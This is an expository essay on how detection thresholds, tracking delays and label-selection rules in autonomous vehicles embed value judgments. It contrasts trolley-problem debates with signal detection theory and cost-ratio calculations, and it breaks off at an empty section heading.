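# Value judgments in the perception thresholds and uncertainty handling of autonomous systems

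## From sensor readings to braking, and where ethics has been looked for

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. It has sensors, a computer that uses their readings to work out what is around the vehicle, and controls for steering, throttle and brakes. The readings are never complete. Rain scatters laser light, a plastic bag returns an echo, and a van hides whoever is standing behind it. The software therefore has to act on evidence of varying strength, and it can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a real hazard that the system fails to report or act on. A *false alarm* is a report of, or reaction to, a hazard that is not there; on the road it shows up as phantom braking. With the same sensors and software, engineers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many of each to accept.

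Most public discussion of the ethics of autonomous vehicles has concerned a different decision, which is whom to hit in the rare crash where the car must choose.

### One pedestrian, seven stages

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van on a wet evening, 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly 16 metres to stop once the brakes engage, which leaves about one second for everything that must happen before braking begins.

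*Sensing* comes first. Cameras record brightness and colour. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves while also measuring how fast things approach. The computer receives pixels, points and echoes, without whatever the van hid or the faintest returns, which signal processing drops as noise.

In *detection*, a neural network looks for regions that resemble objects and gives each a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Engineers set a confidence threshold, the score above which the software accepts a detection. If the woman's dark coat earns her 0.45, a threshold of 0.4 lets her through and a threshold of 0.5 does not. In the second case a conventional design hands the later stages nothing about her from that frame. (Detection theory ties the best threshold to the relative cost of the two errors.)

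*Classification* attaches a label. The network may assign 60 per cent to "pedestrian" and 30 per cent to "cyclist", but many designs pass on only the label with the highest percentage. The philosophers Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the rest of the car relies on this output to slow for a vehicle ahead and not for a piece of litter.

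*Tracking* joins detections from successive frames into a track, a record of one object's positions and speed over time. A single detection could be a reflection, so tracking software often waits for several that match. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels almost three metres. *Prediction* then extends the track into the future. The woman might stop at the edge of the van, walk on or break into a run, and a program short of time keeps only the most likely paths.

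*Planning* compares possible manoeuvres by adding up penalties for the chance of contact, harsh braking, delay and other factors. It outputs one trajectory, without the uncertainty estimates used to choose it. In *braking*, the last stage, a controller turns the trajectory into brake pressure. At this stage or just before it, some vehicles apply action suppression, a rule that delays or blocks a planned action, such as hard braking, even though the software has detected a hazard.

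Current systems blur these boundaries. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes one large learned model. Its sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and produces objects, semantics and "embeddings", which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene without naming what is in it. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, shows a further component that turns these outputs into predictions about other road users and into driving actions. Objects remain part of the design, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the encoder as breaking a scene into dozens of them, from pedestrians to traffic cones. Embeddings probably carry faint evidence further through the system than a list of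 labelled boxes would, but how much of it survives depends on training, and an outsider can't find that in a line of code.

### Who is there to catch the error

The usual terms for how much of the driving a machine does come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the machine handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road and stays responsible. A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions but may prompt the human to take over. Level 4 needs no human within its operating area, and Level 5 would need none anywhere. The 2021 revision groups Levels 0 to 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, according to The Robot Report.

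Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision. SAE International allows such features at any level of driving automation, and from Level 3 upwards avoiding crashes is part of the automated system's function. An engineer tuning a supervised car can accept more missed hazards to reduce false alarms, which annoy customers and can cause rear-end collisions, on the assumption that the driver will catch what the system misses. A driverless car with the same settings has no driver to catch those hazards.

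Tsui reports more than 170 million miles of travel without a human driver through December 2025, with 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes, depending on the measure of severity, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. These figures are totals, and a fleet can greatly reduce total crashes while still shifting some of the remaining crashes from one group of road users to another. The ethical argument began with that possible shift.

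### Trolleys and the Moral Machine

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop it, although the same number of people die in both cases. The philosophical problem is to explain this difference. In the road version, a child runs out in front of a car at a tunnel, and the car's software must either hit the child or steer its own passenger into the wall.

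Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, turned such cases into a survey of unusual size. Their website, which opened in June 2016, collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session. In each, a car was about to crash and would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome he or she preferred. The dilemmas varied nine things:

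- whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether sparing them required the car to swerve

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. Awad and colleagues note that the age preference conflicts with the rules of a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 rejected any distinction based on personal features.

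They also acknowledge that their visitors selected themselves and that every scenario assumed "100% certainty" about who the characters were and who would die. They call this certainty technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The assumption matters a great deal here because it treats the detecting, labelling and predicting that took up most of the car's one second as already done.

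### What the dilemmas leave out

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the transport engineer Goodall (2016) lists four common complaints about trolley cases: they allow only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and seem unrealistic. In one example, a car must decide whether to change lanes. It has 90 per cent confidence that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, puts the chance of her running into the road at 70 per cent, and is 98 per cent certain that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63 per cent chance of a pedestrian in the road, against a 2 per cent chance of a vehicle alongside. If each meant a certain collision, changing lanes would be better unless hitting the vehicle were more than about 31 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian, a comparison of harms that sensor data cannot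 provide.

Goodall shows what it looks like when someone writes the comparison down. A Google patent from 2015 imagines a car stuck behind a truck and considering a move into the left lane to see the traffic light. It assigns each bad event a magnitude and a probability and multiplies them:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
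| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Losing the camera's view from the present position | 10 | 10% | 1 |

On these figures, a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian carries the same weight as a one-in-ten chance of losing a camera view. The numbers are illustrative, and Goodall doubts that any vehicle uses them. But a vehicle must contain some numbers of this kind, whether or not anyone wrote them as a table.

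Goodall's better example, from another patent, involves no emergency. A car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, shifts towards the small car because a crash with it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having asked either group. Goodall favours formal risk management over trolley cases, but he counts this as a flaw in risk management too, since it adds up harm without accounting for who bears it.

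Himmelreich, a philosopher working with Stanford engineers, wrote *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* just after an automated car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Himmelreich found the engineers' lab meetings taken up with how a car should approach a crosswalk. Above walking pace, no car can always stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is impractically slow, so choosing an approach speed means weighing the child's safety against everyone's time. One human driver's habits have little effect, but a program that drives every car applies the same choice at every crosswalk, which is why Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy." Engineers can't avoid the choice by imitating people. Himmelreich cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones.

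Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, summarizes a more technical objection from Himmelreich and then tries to answer it. The objection is that a true dilemma requires both an unavoidable crash and enough control to choose a victim. A car moving slowly enough to have that control is unlikely to face an unavoidable crash, while a faster car that does face one probably lacks the control. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from tyre physics that, given the information available to the car, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If that is right, the question of whom to hit largely disappears, but developers must still decide how much confidence the software must have before it brakes.

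In *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution paper, Roff (2018) objects that trolley dilemmas misdescribe how driving software computes. Roff expects the software to resemble a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model the true state of the world is hidden, so the software holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every action and every reading. A policy maps beliefs to actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. This process has no single moment of choice. To teach such a system what to do about trolleys, engineers would have to run it through the case hundreds or thousands of times with the right answer marked, but people disagree about the right answer. Roff locates the ethics in the design of the reward, where engineers decide what counts and how much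 of one good to give up for another.

Other work looks for ethics in perception rather than in the reward. *Autonomous Vehicles and Avoiding the Trolley (Dilemma)* (2020) asks ethicists to examine machine perception and classification instead of Moral Machine choices, a position close to the one examined below. In engineering, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) warns that emphasis on rare dilemmas can obscure everyday choices about following distance and yielding.

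### What the defenders keep

Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never occurs. No gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure and volume are related in real gases. Trolley cases likewise isolate which features of an act matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by ramming him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Most people would not require this, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

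Uncertainty, on this view, changes less than the critics think. Keeling writes the standard rule for choosing under risk as

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where each ω is a way the world might be, *cr* is the software's degree of belief in it, and *u* is the moral value of the outcome *x* that action *a* would have there. Trolley cases bear only on *u*. The critics are talking about *cr*, and there is no use in computing expected value before settling what is valuable.

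Separating factual probabilities from ethical weights seems logically sound, but the separation fails in a staged system, where perception filters detections before planning. If the detection of a woman falls below the threshold, it never enters the sum, and the software plans as if the probability that she is there were near zero. No weight on her life, however carefully chosen, can make up for that. Whoever set the threshold has therefore already traded her safety against smoother driving, within the probability term that was supposed to contain only facts.

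Keeling gives up one use of trolley cases, as inputs to algorithms that tell a car what to do in a given crash. Basl and Behrends explain why that use fails for a machine that learns. They imagine two programmers who both want to save the most lives but disagree about how much of the training data should show unavoidable crashes. More crash scenarios might improve the car's conduct in a crash but worsen its ordinary driving, so that it crashes more often. The programmers may therefore be right to leave such scenarios out, even if the car then, on rare occasions, hits five people and spares one. They would still be following the principle that the trolley case supported, which applies to the design of the whole system, including its thresholds.

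People in the industry disagree about all of this. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, put two dilemmas to 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles, then altered the details to see who would change their answer. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, it must either hit a fallen boulder and kill its occupant or swerve and kill someone on the pavement. Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, ten to the rules of the road, and ten to who had taken on the risk. *All things equal* classes six answers as evasive, but one of those six experts said that the car had more than two options and should decide by distributing risk, which seems closer to Goodall's first complaint than to evasion. Another expert, who did engage with the dilemmas, doubted that a car would know how many people were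 involved. A third defended steering towards a lone pedestrian because groups are harder to predict, which treats a fact about forecasting software as a moral reason. The sample was mostly Western, the follow-up questions differed from person to person, and answers about imagined crashes are weak evidence of how these experts set real systems.

### A claim that evidence could count against

It is easy to show that the settings for detection, labelling, tracking, prediction and braking matter. The stronger claim is that, when automated vehicles put people at risk, these settings determine who bears that risk more often than any explicit rule for choosing between victims does.

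We can test whether a setting helps to fix the risk by rerunning the same scene with another value that a competent engineer could have defended. It does if a different person gets hurt or the same person's chance of injury changes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with planning software at a T-junction. The car stopped and let another vehicle pass when the planner counted the risk to others or to everyone together, but turned first when the planner counted only the car's own risk. Raising the other vehicles' assumed uncertainty about the car's motion made it wait for a wider gap instead of merging into a narrow one. These few worked examples were chosen to illustrate, and they show only that the test can be run.

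Several findings would count against the claim. Investigators might find crashes in which the software had identified everyone correctly and in good time, and the outcome depended on a choice among them. Reruns might show that no defensible setting would have helped, because the woman came out from behind the van too late for the car to stop. Errors might be spread so evenly that a threshold changes how many people get hurt but not which people. Or designers might pass every faint possibility to the planner and assess it there using explicit weights, which would then affect the outcome far more than the earlier settings. Plain defects, such as a bug that deletes a detected pedestrian, count neither for nor against the claim, even if they kill someone, because nobody chose them over an alternative.

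## What a detection threshold says about false alarms and misses

The woman in the dark coat had a score of 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5. Whether 0.5 is defensible depends on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to brake for a shadow. Signal detection theory connects the threshold to that comparison. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived its central formula in 1954 for electronic signals, and psychologists including David Green and John Swets applied the theory to human perception. Doctors, weather forecasters and fraud investigators now use the same mathematics.

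### Hits, false alarms and the curve that joins them

The theory starts from a single measurement that tends to be higher when a condition is present than when it is absent. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use the example of pressure inside the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In their simplified figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will diagnose it in some healthy patients (false alarms) and fail to diagnose it in some sick ones (misses). Moving the cut-off changes the number of each error, but no cut-off eliminates both.

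A pedestrian detector has the same difficulty. Rain and a dark coat lower a real person's score, and a life-size poster raises the score of an empty pavement. If an engineer plots the detector's scores for thousands of scenes, the scores for scenes with a pedestrian form one hump, and the scores for scenes without one form another that overlaps it. A hit is a real hazard that scores above the threshold, and a miss is one that scores below it. A false alarm is a harmless scene that scores above the threshold, and a correct rejection is one that scores below it. The hit rate is the share of real hazards that are hits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that are false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

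Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, work through a case in which both humps are bell curves of the same width, with centres two standard deviations (a measure of width) apart. A threshold halfway between the centres gives 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms. Moving it down from there by one and a half standard deviations raises hits to 99 per cent, but 69 per cent of harmless scenes then set off an alarm. Moving it up from the midpoint by the same amount cuts false alarms to 1 per cent and hits to 31 per cent.

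The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. If a detector guesses at random, its curve is a straight diagonal line because the two rates are always equal. A better detector's curve bows towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". One pair of rates is enough to compute it under the bell-curve assumption:

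$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The position of the threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is separate from d′. Swets and colleagues compare a radiologist's threshold that finds 80 per cent of breast cancers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy women with one that finds 95 per cent and wrongly flags 50 per cent. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the first and 1.64 for the second, so the skill is practically the same and only the threshold differs. A regulator who compared two pedestrian detectors by hit rate alone could easily mistake a difference in threshold for a difference in quality.

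### From costs to a threshold, and back again

Suppose the software puts the probability of a hazard at *p* and must either brake or carry on. If it brakes, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it has done so for nothing. If it carries on, there is a chance of *p* that it has ignored something real. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Braking is then the cheaper choice on average when

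$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{FA}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}$$

where the two *C*s are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. The formula also runs backwards. At a threshold *t* the two expected costs are equal, so

$$\frac{C_{miss}}{C_{FA}} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

A detection threshold's *implied cost ratio* is how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for that threshold to minimise expected cost.

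| Probability threshold | Implied cost ratio | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 0.02 | 49 | A miss is 49 times as bad |
| 0.05 | 19 | A miss is 19 times as bad |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | A miss is half as bad again |
| 0.5 | 1 | The two errors are equally bad |
| 0.9 | 1/9 | A false alarm is 9 times as bad as a miss |

Swets and colleagues discuss thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05 for mammography. If 0.45 were the true probability that the woman is in the road, a car that braked only at 0.5 would suit someone who thinks hitting her is no worse than stopping unnecessarily. Hardly anyone thinks that, or even that hitting her is only one and a half times as bad. So if a real car has a threshold of 0.5, either its scores are not probabilities or nobody derived the threshold from how bad each error is.

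A detector's raw output is often better thought of as evidence than as a probability. Bayes' theorem turns one into the other. It multiplies the odds of a hazard before the reading by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a given score comes from a hazard than from a harmless scene. Putting that into the braking rule, and restoring the costs of correct decisions, gives

$$\frac{f(x\mid \text{hazard})}{f(x\mid \text{no hazard})} > \frac{P(\text{no hazard})}{P(\text{hazard})}\times\frac{C_{FA}-C_{CR}}{C_{miss}-C_{hit}}$$

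with CR for a correct rejection. This is the result that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox reached. The right-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at its best point, so anyone who knows the curve and the costs can find the threshold.

The best threshold also depends on the base rate, the share of events in which a hazard is really present. The base rate can matter more than how bad each error is judged to be. Kaivanto and Steel take a figure from American medicine that treats missing a case of tuberculosis as 400 times as bad as a false positive, and apply it to a mediocre test with a d′ of 1. Where 5 people in 10,000 have the disease, their figure for the United States, the best threshold finds 14 per cent of the sick and flags 1.6 per cent of the healthy. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where 87 in 10,000 had it, the best threshold with the same 400-to-1 weighting finds 96 per cent of the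 sick and flags 78 per cent of the healthy.

Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, had already described the task as picking a threshold to suit a particular situation and purpose. Kaivanto and Steel add that a health service acts as if prisoners' lives were worth less when it keeps the general threshold for tuberculosis in prisons, some of which have many times the outside rate of the disease. If a car requires equally strong evidence of a pedestrian on an empty motorway and outside a school at closing time, its threshold likewise implies a lower value for the pedestrian near the school, unless something else in the software allows for the difference in base rate.

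This mathematics does not determine how bad a false alarm or a miss is. Neyman and Pearson (1933) made this point in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, on which much of modern hypothesis testing rests. They recall Laplace's question of how many judges should have to vote to convict a prisoner before he is convicted. They write that whether convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control the two errors, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

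Investigators often fix one error rate at a customary level, such as 5 per cent, and then reduce the other as far as they can. This avoids stating how bad each error is, but the resulting threshold still implies a judgment about it. For a detector with a d′ of 2, Kaivanto and Steel calculate that a 5 per cent false-alarm rate puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 3.63. That threshold suits someone who thinks a miss is 2.75 times as bad as a false alarm if harmless events outnumber hazards by ten to one, or about 2,750 times as bad if they outnumber hazards by 10,000 to one.

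### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of hazards and wrongly reacts to 1 per cent of harmless events, on roads where one event in 10,000 is a hazard. In a million events, it would report 99 of the 100 hazards and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Just under 1 per cent of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

The detector is good at telling hazardous scenes from harmless ones. Its d′ is 4.65, which means that, given one of each, it would score the hazardous scene higher about 9,995 times in 10,000. Its alarms are mostly false because hazards are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that, for the same reason, even when a warning system for drivers has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of its alarms will come before a true collision.

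*SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a review for the US Department of Transportation by Smith and Zhang (2004), reports preliminary results from a field test in which a forward-collision warning sounded about four times every 100 miles. It compares this with an estimate that a vehicle has a 9 per cent chance of hitting another from behind in a police-reported crash during a working life of 11.5 years. At 12,000 miles a year, a vehicle would give roughly 5,500 warnings over that life, against an expected 0.09 crashes. Near misses deserve a warning too, but Smith and Zhang still expected nuisance alerts to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude. The first 15 drivers in the test tended to call the system unreliable.

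Drivers who stop believing an alarm are slower to act on it when it is right. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) describe operators who respond to such warnings late or not at all, so a false alarm can contribute to a later collision. Not every unnecessary warning has this effect. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, distinguish random false alarms from warnings whose cause the driver can see, such as a pedestrian who walks towards a bus while waving it on. They cite a 2015 survey in which 61 per cent of owners had received warnings without perceiving any risk, but only 12 per cent found the warnings annoying.

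A high share of false alarms does not by itself show that a threshold is too low. In the example with a million events, if the scores for hazards and harmless events follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold sits halfway between them, where the likelihood ratio is 1. Because harmless events outnumber hazards by 9,999 to one, this threshold is optimal if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who thinks a miss is only 99 times as bad should raise the threshold by about one standard deviation. The detector would then catch 91 of the 100 hazards instead of 99, and false alarms would fall from 9,999 to about 450. Two careful engineers could disagree about whether to accept eight more misses in exchange for about 9,500 fewer false alarms.

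At the raised threshold, about one alarm in six is real, but an event that only just reaches the threshold has a 1 per cent chance of being real. Setting the threshold there implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An outsider who calculated this ratio from the average alarm instead of the borderline event would get 5.

### Where the inference from threshold to values fails

Kaivanto and Steel call the backward calculation "reverse engineering" and claim only that it finds values that would justify a threshold. The people who chose the threshold may have had other reasons, such as convenience or inertia. Swets and colleagues criticise statistical programs that return only a yes or no, using a threshold that is often unexplained and may be the one that produces the most correct decisions. Counting correct decisions gives false alarms and misses equal weight, and where one event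 in 10,000 is a hazard, software that never brakes is correct 99.99 per cent of the time.

A team that tunes a pedestrian detector to win a benchmark adopts the weights in the benchmark's scoring formula, perhaps without looking at them. The detector's threshold is then poor evidence of what the team values. But the relative weight it implies for misses and false alarms still describes how the car treats people, because a pedestrian runs the same risk whether an engineer chose the threshold carefully or left it at the default.

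The calculation also assumes that the score is a probability, which a neural network's score may not be. Suppose engineers train a network on scenes of which half contain a hazard, and in those scenes a score of 0.9 does mean a 90 per cent chance of a hazard. The likelihood ratio is then 9. On a road where only one scene in 1,000 contains a hazard, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of a little under 1 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 on that road therefore implies that a miss is 111 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas treating the score as a probability would suggest that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. Engineers call the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies *calibration*. If they don't check it, they can misjudge the implied ratio by a factor of about 1,000, as in this example.

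A threshold may control only whether the system accepts a detection, not whether the car brakes for it. A car might accept any detection scoring above 0.1 but brake only if the object also has a stable track and a predicted path across the lane. The 0.1 threshold then reveals little about how its designers weighed a collision against a needless stop. If the system must tell several kinds of object apart, the harm from a misclassification also depends on which kinds it confuses.

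### When braking helps only a little, or does harm

The simple rule assumed that a hit costs nothing. A car that detects a pedestrian late may brake and still hit her, at a lower speed. If braking prevents only a share *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+e\,C_{miss}}$$

If engineers think that hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at a 1 per cent probability that a pedestrian is ahead when braking would prevent all the harm, and at about 9 per cent when it would prevent only a tenth. Someone who saw only the 9 per cent threshold and assumed that braking prevents all the harm would wrongly conclude that the engineers consider a collision only about 10 times as bad as a needless stop. Because braking prevents more harm at 60 metres than at 15, using the same threshold at every distance implies a different valuation of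 the pedestrian at each.

The size of this effect can be calculated from a 1991 study of lead poisoning that Kaivanto and Steel use. A missed case cost 6,159 dollars, and a detected case still cost 4,361 because treatment undid only part of the harm. A false positive cost 168 dollars and a correct all-clear 63. Dividing the cost of a miss by the cost of a false positive gives a ratio of 37. The full formula instead divides the extra cost of missing a case rather than detecting it by the extra cost of a false positive over a correct all-clear. This gives a ratio of 17 and raises the right probability threshold from about 2.7 to 5.5 per cent.

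False alarms can also cause injuries directly. Nadler and colleagues, who work for the US Department of Transportation, compare three settings of a pedestrian warning on a city bus over 100 miles of driving. They assume that hitting a pedestrian costs 2 million dollars, and that the driver hits one after 1 in 1,000 correct warnings, 1 in 100 false alarms and 1 in 10 misses.

| Warning setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost (US dollars) |
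|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns seldom | 8 | 2 | 2 | 456,000 |
| Intermediate | 9 | 1 | 3 | 278,000 |
| Warns readily | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 439,800 |

The setting that almost eliminates misses costs nearly as much as the one that misses most. Compared with the intermediate setting, it avoids 0.9 of a miss, which saves about $178,000, but adds 17 false alarms, which cost $340,000. The figures are invented, but they show that "when in doubt, warn" can be bad advice even for someone who cares only about pedestrians.

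Nadler and colleagues doubt that the chances of a strike would stay fixed as the threshold changed. They cite an experiment in which drivers whose system gave 50 per cent false alarms crashed less than drivers whose system gave 25 per cent or none, presumably because they trusted it less and watched the road. So when a human is supervising, changing the threshold also changes the costs in the formula.

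Their sum includes only pedestrians the bus hits, although they also warn that hard braking can injure riders, some of whom are standing. Including riders would add to the harm counted for false alarms and raise the best threshold. It would also combine two groups in one total, since misses injure people outside the bus and needless braking injures people inside it. Goodall's objection to risk management therefore applies fully to the threshold formula, because a cost ratio of 20 describes how somebody weighs the two errors but not whether the people who suffer from one also benefit from avoiding the other.

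### Better sensors

Better lidar and larger networks push the two bell curves apart, so the threshold's position matters less. If the curves are equally wide, multiplying the weight given to a miss by *k* moves the best threshold by (ln *k*)/d′ standard deviations. Two people who disagree tenfold about that weight would therefore set thresholds 2.3 standard deviations apart on a detector with a d′ of 1, but only half a standard deviation apart on one with a d′ of 4.65. Kaivanto and Steel likewise find that the balance between the two error rates becomes less responsive to values as discrimination improves, though it never stops responding.

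A more accurate detector can also be used either to catch more targets or to raise fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists read mammograms with the help of a checklist and a computed probability of cancer. At their old false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the aid raised their hit rate from 67 to 80 per cent. Alternatively, they could have kept roughly the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20 to 8 per cent. For 1,000 patients at a hospital where 32 per cent have cancer, the choice is between finding 42 more cancers and sparing 82 healthy women a false positive. A car company that installs a better sensor has the same choice between catching more hazards and reducing unnecessary braking, and the sensor's specification does not show which it chose.

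A better detector may not make both false alarms and misses rarer. When hazards are rare and a detector is close to useless, the best policy may be almost never to brake. A somewhat better detector makes braking worthwhile, which causes more false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel show that one of the two error rates can rise in this way before further improvement lowers both.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the scene rather than the sensors. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, Jones gives two reasons why earlier alerts are more often unnecessary. The sensor may have been wrong, or the scene may have changed so that a real hazard no longer threatens anyone. A woman walking briskly towards the kerb may stop there or step into the road, and even perfect sensors could not show which she will do. The car could wait to find out,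 but it would then have less distance in which to stop.

A pedestrian may also be completely hidden. Nadler and colleagues imagine a van stopped beside a marked crossing. An attentive driver slows down because somebody could walk out from behind it, but the bus's sensors cannot see past the van and give no warning. Software could slow the bus at every such van, but this would cause delays even when nobody is there. However good the sensors are, deciding how much delay to accept still means weighing it against the harm to the one person who is there.

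## Class labels and the cost of confusing one thing with another

An engineer who sets a detection threshold weighs two kinds of error against each other, but a network that also has to classify what it detects can make many more. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs, has 19 classes, so a network trained on it can confuse one class with another in 342 ways. Most of these confusions matter little. A car that mistakes a bus for a lorry will still avoid it, but it may not stop if it mistakes a pedestrian for road surface.

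### The most probable label

A network can classify whole objects or individual pixels. Labelling every pixel in an image is called *semantic segmentation*. In either case, the network assigns a probability to every class, and the system usually keeps only the most probable label.

That sounds like a way of keeping values out of it. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, show why it isn't. Let *c*(*k*, *y*) be the cost of choosing label *k* when the truth is *y*. A table of all these costs is a *confusion cost matrix*, and the label with the lowest expected cost for an input *x* is

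$$\hat{k}=\arg\min_{k}\ \sum_{y} c(k,y)\,p(y\mid x)$$

If the matrix assigns 1 to every confusion and 0 to every correct label, the sum for label *k* is the probability that *k* is wrong, or 1 − *p*(*k* | *x*). The most probable class has the smallest sum, so picking it is equivalent to using this matrix, in which taking a person for road is as bad as taking a building for a tree. Chan and colleagues call this valuation "robotistic".

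In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that assigns a patch of an image a 60 per cent probability of being "street" and a 40 per cent probability of being "dog". Suppose that overlooking a dog is twice as bad as detecting one that isn't there.

| Label chosen | Cost if it is street | Cost if it is a dog | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Street" | 0 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |
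| "Dog" | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

The software should choose "dog", although "street" is more probable. With only two classes, the calculation reduces to the earlier threshold formula, and the software should choose "dog" whenever its probability is above one third.

With three or more classes, how the classes are divided can change which label is chosen. Suppose a patch gets 45 per cent for "road", 30 per cent for "pedestrian" and 25 per cent for "cyclist". A person is probably there, but "road" is the most probable label because two classes split the probability of a person. Merging those two classes would reverse the result. A cost matrix can also correct it. In their experiments, Chan and colleagues set the cost of confusing two similar classes at 0.1. If we use that value for confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist, and 1 for confusing either with road, "road" has an expected cost of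 0.55 and "pedestrian" has one of 0.475, so "pedestrian" is chosen.

The usual rule also favours common classes when the network is unsure, and people fill far fewer pixels than road does. The maximum likelihood rule, a well-known alternative, makes the cost of overlooking a class inversely proportional to how often the class appears. A class that fills 1 per cent of the training pixels then counts 30 times as much as one that fills 30 per cent. This rule finds more objects in rare classes but raises many more false alarms. Nobody chose the resulting cost matrix for its effects on people, since it gives a rare kind of signpost as much weight as an equally rare kind of person.

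### One network, three sets of costs

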